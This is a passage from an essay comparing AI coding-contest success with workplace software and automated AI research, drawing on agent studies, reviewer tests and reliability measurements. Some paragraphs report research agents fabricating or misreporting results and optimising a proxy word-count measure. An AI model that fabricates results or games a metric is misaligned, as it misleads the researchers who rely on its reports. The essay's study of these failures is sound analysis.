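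AI companies can then train their models on this kind of work. One company employee at the CSET workshop had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand training environments (practice tasks for reinforcement learning), far more than he could have made alone. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the serious competitors are trying to automate AI research before any other job, which would explain why coding agents were almost the only competent agents in 2025.

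It's less clear how far such practice carries over to other tasks. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, why a model that becomes superhuman at coding contests doesn't also become a more tasteful programmer in general. Sutskever began his answer with the example of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A medal won after that much practice is weaker evidence of general ability than the same medal won after 100 hours, and AI models have had far more practice than any student.

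Anthropic uses Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is taking over the perspiration. But these percentages measure effort, and the results can depend heavily on the 1%. A team that picks a fruitful direction half the time gets twice as much from its experiments as a team that picks one a quarter of the time, even if picking takes an hour a month. AI could make up for the second team's poor choices by letting it try twice as many directions, if the team has enough computing power and can recognise success. Both conditions often hold for small models but are much harder to meet for the largest training runs, which Clark accepts may be harder to automate because they cost so much and need so many people.

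Anthropic also suggests that research taste, the skill of choosing problems, judging which results to trust and abandoning dead ends, may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires. It cites explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles as earlier examples. These are fair precedents, since nobody had a precise formula for scoring an explanation of a joke. But a reader can judge such an explanation in seconds, whereas a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so AI has far fewer examples to learn from. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce good judgment, but it does not expect this to stall progress.

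### Research as a workplace

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work without a fixed score. It gave them the central questions of two papers that were under submission to a leading conference and not yet public. One question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when changes in incoming data have made a model less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

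They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas also resembled the human authors' ideas. But the agents handled failed experiments badly. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings and, when none helped, concluded that no way of using them could. Both stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

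An AI reviewer read the drafts about fifteen times and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could teach AI research taste by using the reviewers' verdicts as rewards in training, as they already use automatic tests. This reviewer's rejections don't show that they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

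Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 kept the researchers from testing it, though GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Perhaps most importantly, Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving known scores.

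The agents in that study did not have to choose their question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

Research results can also be misleading, which is seldom true of a contest verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found only five cases of helper agents inventing or misreporting results, and the main agent caught all five. The tasks were different, but newer agents may well be more accurate about what they ran, even though they still drew the wrong conclusions from it.

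The workplace comparison is strongest for large experiments. A company can afford few full-scale training runs, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects people to keep deciding who gets the computing power. He also argues that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. A team has to make those last gains without making the model worse at anything else, so it can't keep every change that raises one score. He recalls the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, which searched automatically for better model designs and settings but never changed his job. But AutoML is a weak guide to current agents, because they can write and debug the whole experiment.

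Some of the knowledge researchers need is in old code, and some is only in people's heads. Old code now seems the smaller obstacle to automation. In 2025, new data scientists at Anthropic were already having Claude read the company's code to explain how its data systems fitted together, and OpenAI staff report that agents excel at fixing problems in its internal research systems. Learning from experience on the job, as a researcher usually would from repeated failed training runs, looks harder. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, could keep notes on lessons from a complex board game but did not improve over 30 games.

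### Whether the gap is only a delay

A third view is that contest success came first, and that gains in developer productivity and the automation of research will follow as agents improve. Clark points out that AI started with weak results on the benchmarks where it now does well, and that large gains often followed within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a common reason for expecting AI systems to progress to longer tasks. A system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically ready to guide a million-line project for years.

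A delay and a lasting difference can look almost the same at first. In this invented example, an automatic score rises over four periods, while human reviewers' scores either follow one period behind or level off.

| Score | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Human reviewers, one period behind | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Human reviewers, levelling off | 20% | 35% | 45% | 48% |

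After two periods, the two sets of human scores differ by only five points, which a small study could easily miss. METR's study of maintainers' reviews, the closest real equivalent, found only weak evidence that the gap between the two kinds of score was widening.

From 2025 to 2026, METR's returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a likely speed-up, which is the direction of change expected if there is a delay. The work records also show gains. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that AI can't help experts with code they know well.

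Early gains are weaker evidence that the gap will close, because some accounts of a lasting difference predict them too. Amdahl's law, for example, limits the total gain but not the first gains. Toner and colleagues describe another account, the "expanding pie", in which AI automates one task after another while people keep finding new kinds of work that further progress requires. Research could then go very fast and still depend on people.

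Steady improvement on work without a score would be better evidence for a delay, but so far the improvement has been patchy. Anthropic's models got better at suggesting the next step in a research session, but newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between safety proposals. Kirgis and colleagues found that letting Opus 4.8 reason at length improved its writing and its use of past research, but the same kinds of failure remained. They plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. Rising scores would strongly support a delay, because a model can't have memorized unpublished findings.

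Reliability may also distinguish between the two possibilities. In early 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, compared 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy had improved substantially, but reliability had improved only modestly. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, did worse when someone reworded the instructions, and were poor at detecting when they were wrong.

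An inconsistent agent can still do well in a contest, because the judge identifies which of its submissions is correct. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten submissions give it a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. A researcher with ten conflicting answers and no judge has to work out which to believe. Todd estimates that Opus 4.6, whose time horizon is about half a day at a 50% success rate, has a time horizon of only about an hour at 80%.

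Rabanser and colleagues accept that the gap could close soon. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They expect slower progress because they think cutting failures from 10% to 1% will be about as hard as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%. Kapoor and Narayanan had criticized the distance between benchmarks and real-world use a year and a half earlier in *AI Agents That Matter*, which argues that a narrow focus on accuracy led to needlessly complex and costly agents.

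### Where the comparison itself may fail

A trial of AI assistance can overstate or understate how close AI is to full automation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a tool doesn't need to be as reliable if someone reviews its output. AI could therefore speed up every researcher without being close to replacing any of them.

A small speed-up can also come shortly before a large one. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, a developer whose AI succeeds 90% of the time needs 41 minutes on average. If the AI became reliable enough for the developer to stop checking its work, only the 15 minutes of explanation would remain, and the speed-up would rise from about 1.5 times to 4 times.

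Companies could even tolerate frequent failures if they could identify the successes quickly. Suppose one project in 20 succeeded. At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for model use, 20 attempts would cost at most $60,000, plus processors. But their experts took days to review a paper thoroughly. At two days per paper, finding the successful one could take 40 days of an expert's time.

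AI companies also adopt their own tools unusually fast. Toner and colleagues note that these companies' researchers know their models well enough to give them suitable tasks, and that the companies adapt new models to AI research early because they know that work best. The maintainers in METR's 2025 trial had neither advantage, so their results may understate the gains inside AI companies. One successful researcher at the workshop said models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, though he was describing well-chosen tasks.

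The contest comparison has its own problem, because an agent can raise a score without achieving what people wanted the score to measure. The agent studying personality trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. A model could score well by learning little more than the vocabulary. One human reviewer called the measure potentially circular.

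Lambert raises the same concern about whole models, since people don't necessarily find a model with lower prediction error more useful. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) goes further and argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Competitive programmers largely avoid this problem because the highest score wins by definition.

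The table compares the three activities on the features that matter most to these arguments. In most rows, the answer for AI research is mixed because AI research includes work similar to each of the other two activities.

| Feature | Contests | Workplace software | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear score | yes, and the score is the goal | partial; tests miss faults that reviewers find | yes for speed or prediction error, no for whether a finding matters |
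| Cheap trials | yes, up to the submission limit | cheap to run, but each attempt may use a reviewer's time | yes on small models, no for full-scale training |
| Quick feedback | usually minutes | minutes from tests, longer from reviewers, years for upkeep | often hours for small experiments, months for a choice of direction |
| Self-contained context | yes, in the problem statement | no; it depends on old code and colleagues' knowledge | yes in benchmark tasks, seldom in a company's own projects |
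| Need for human review | almost none | high, though some teams now leave it to AI | low when a trusted test exists, otherwise high and dependent on scarce experts |
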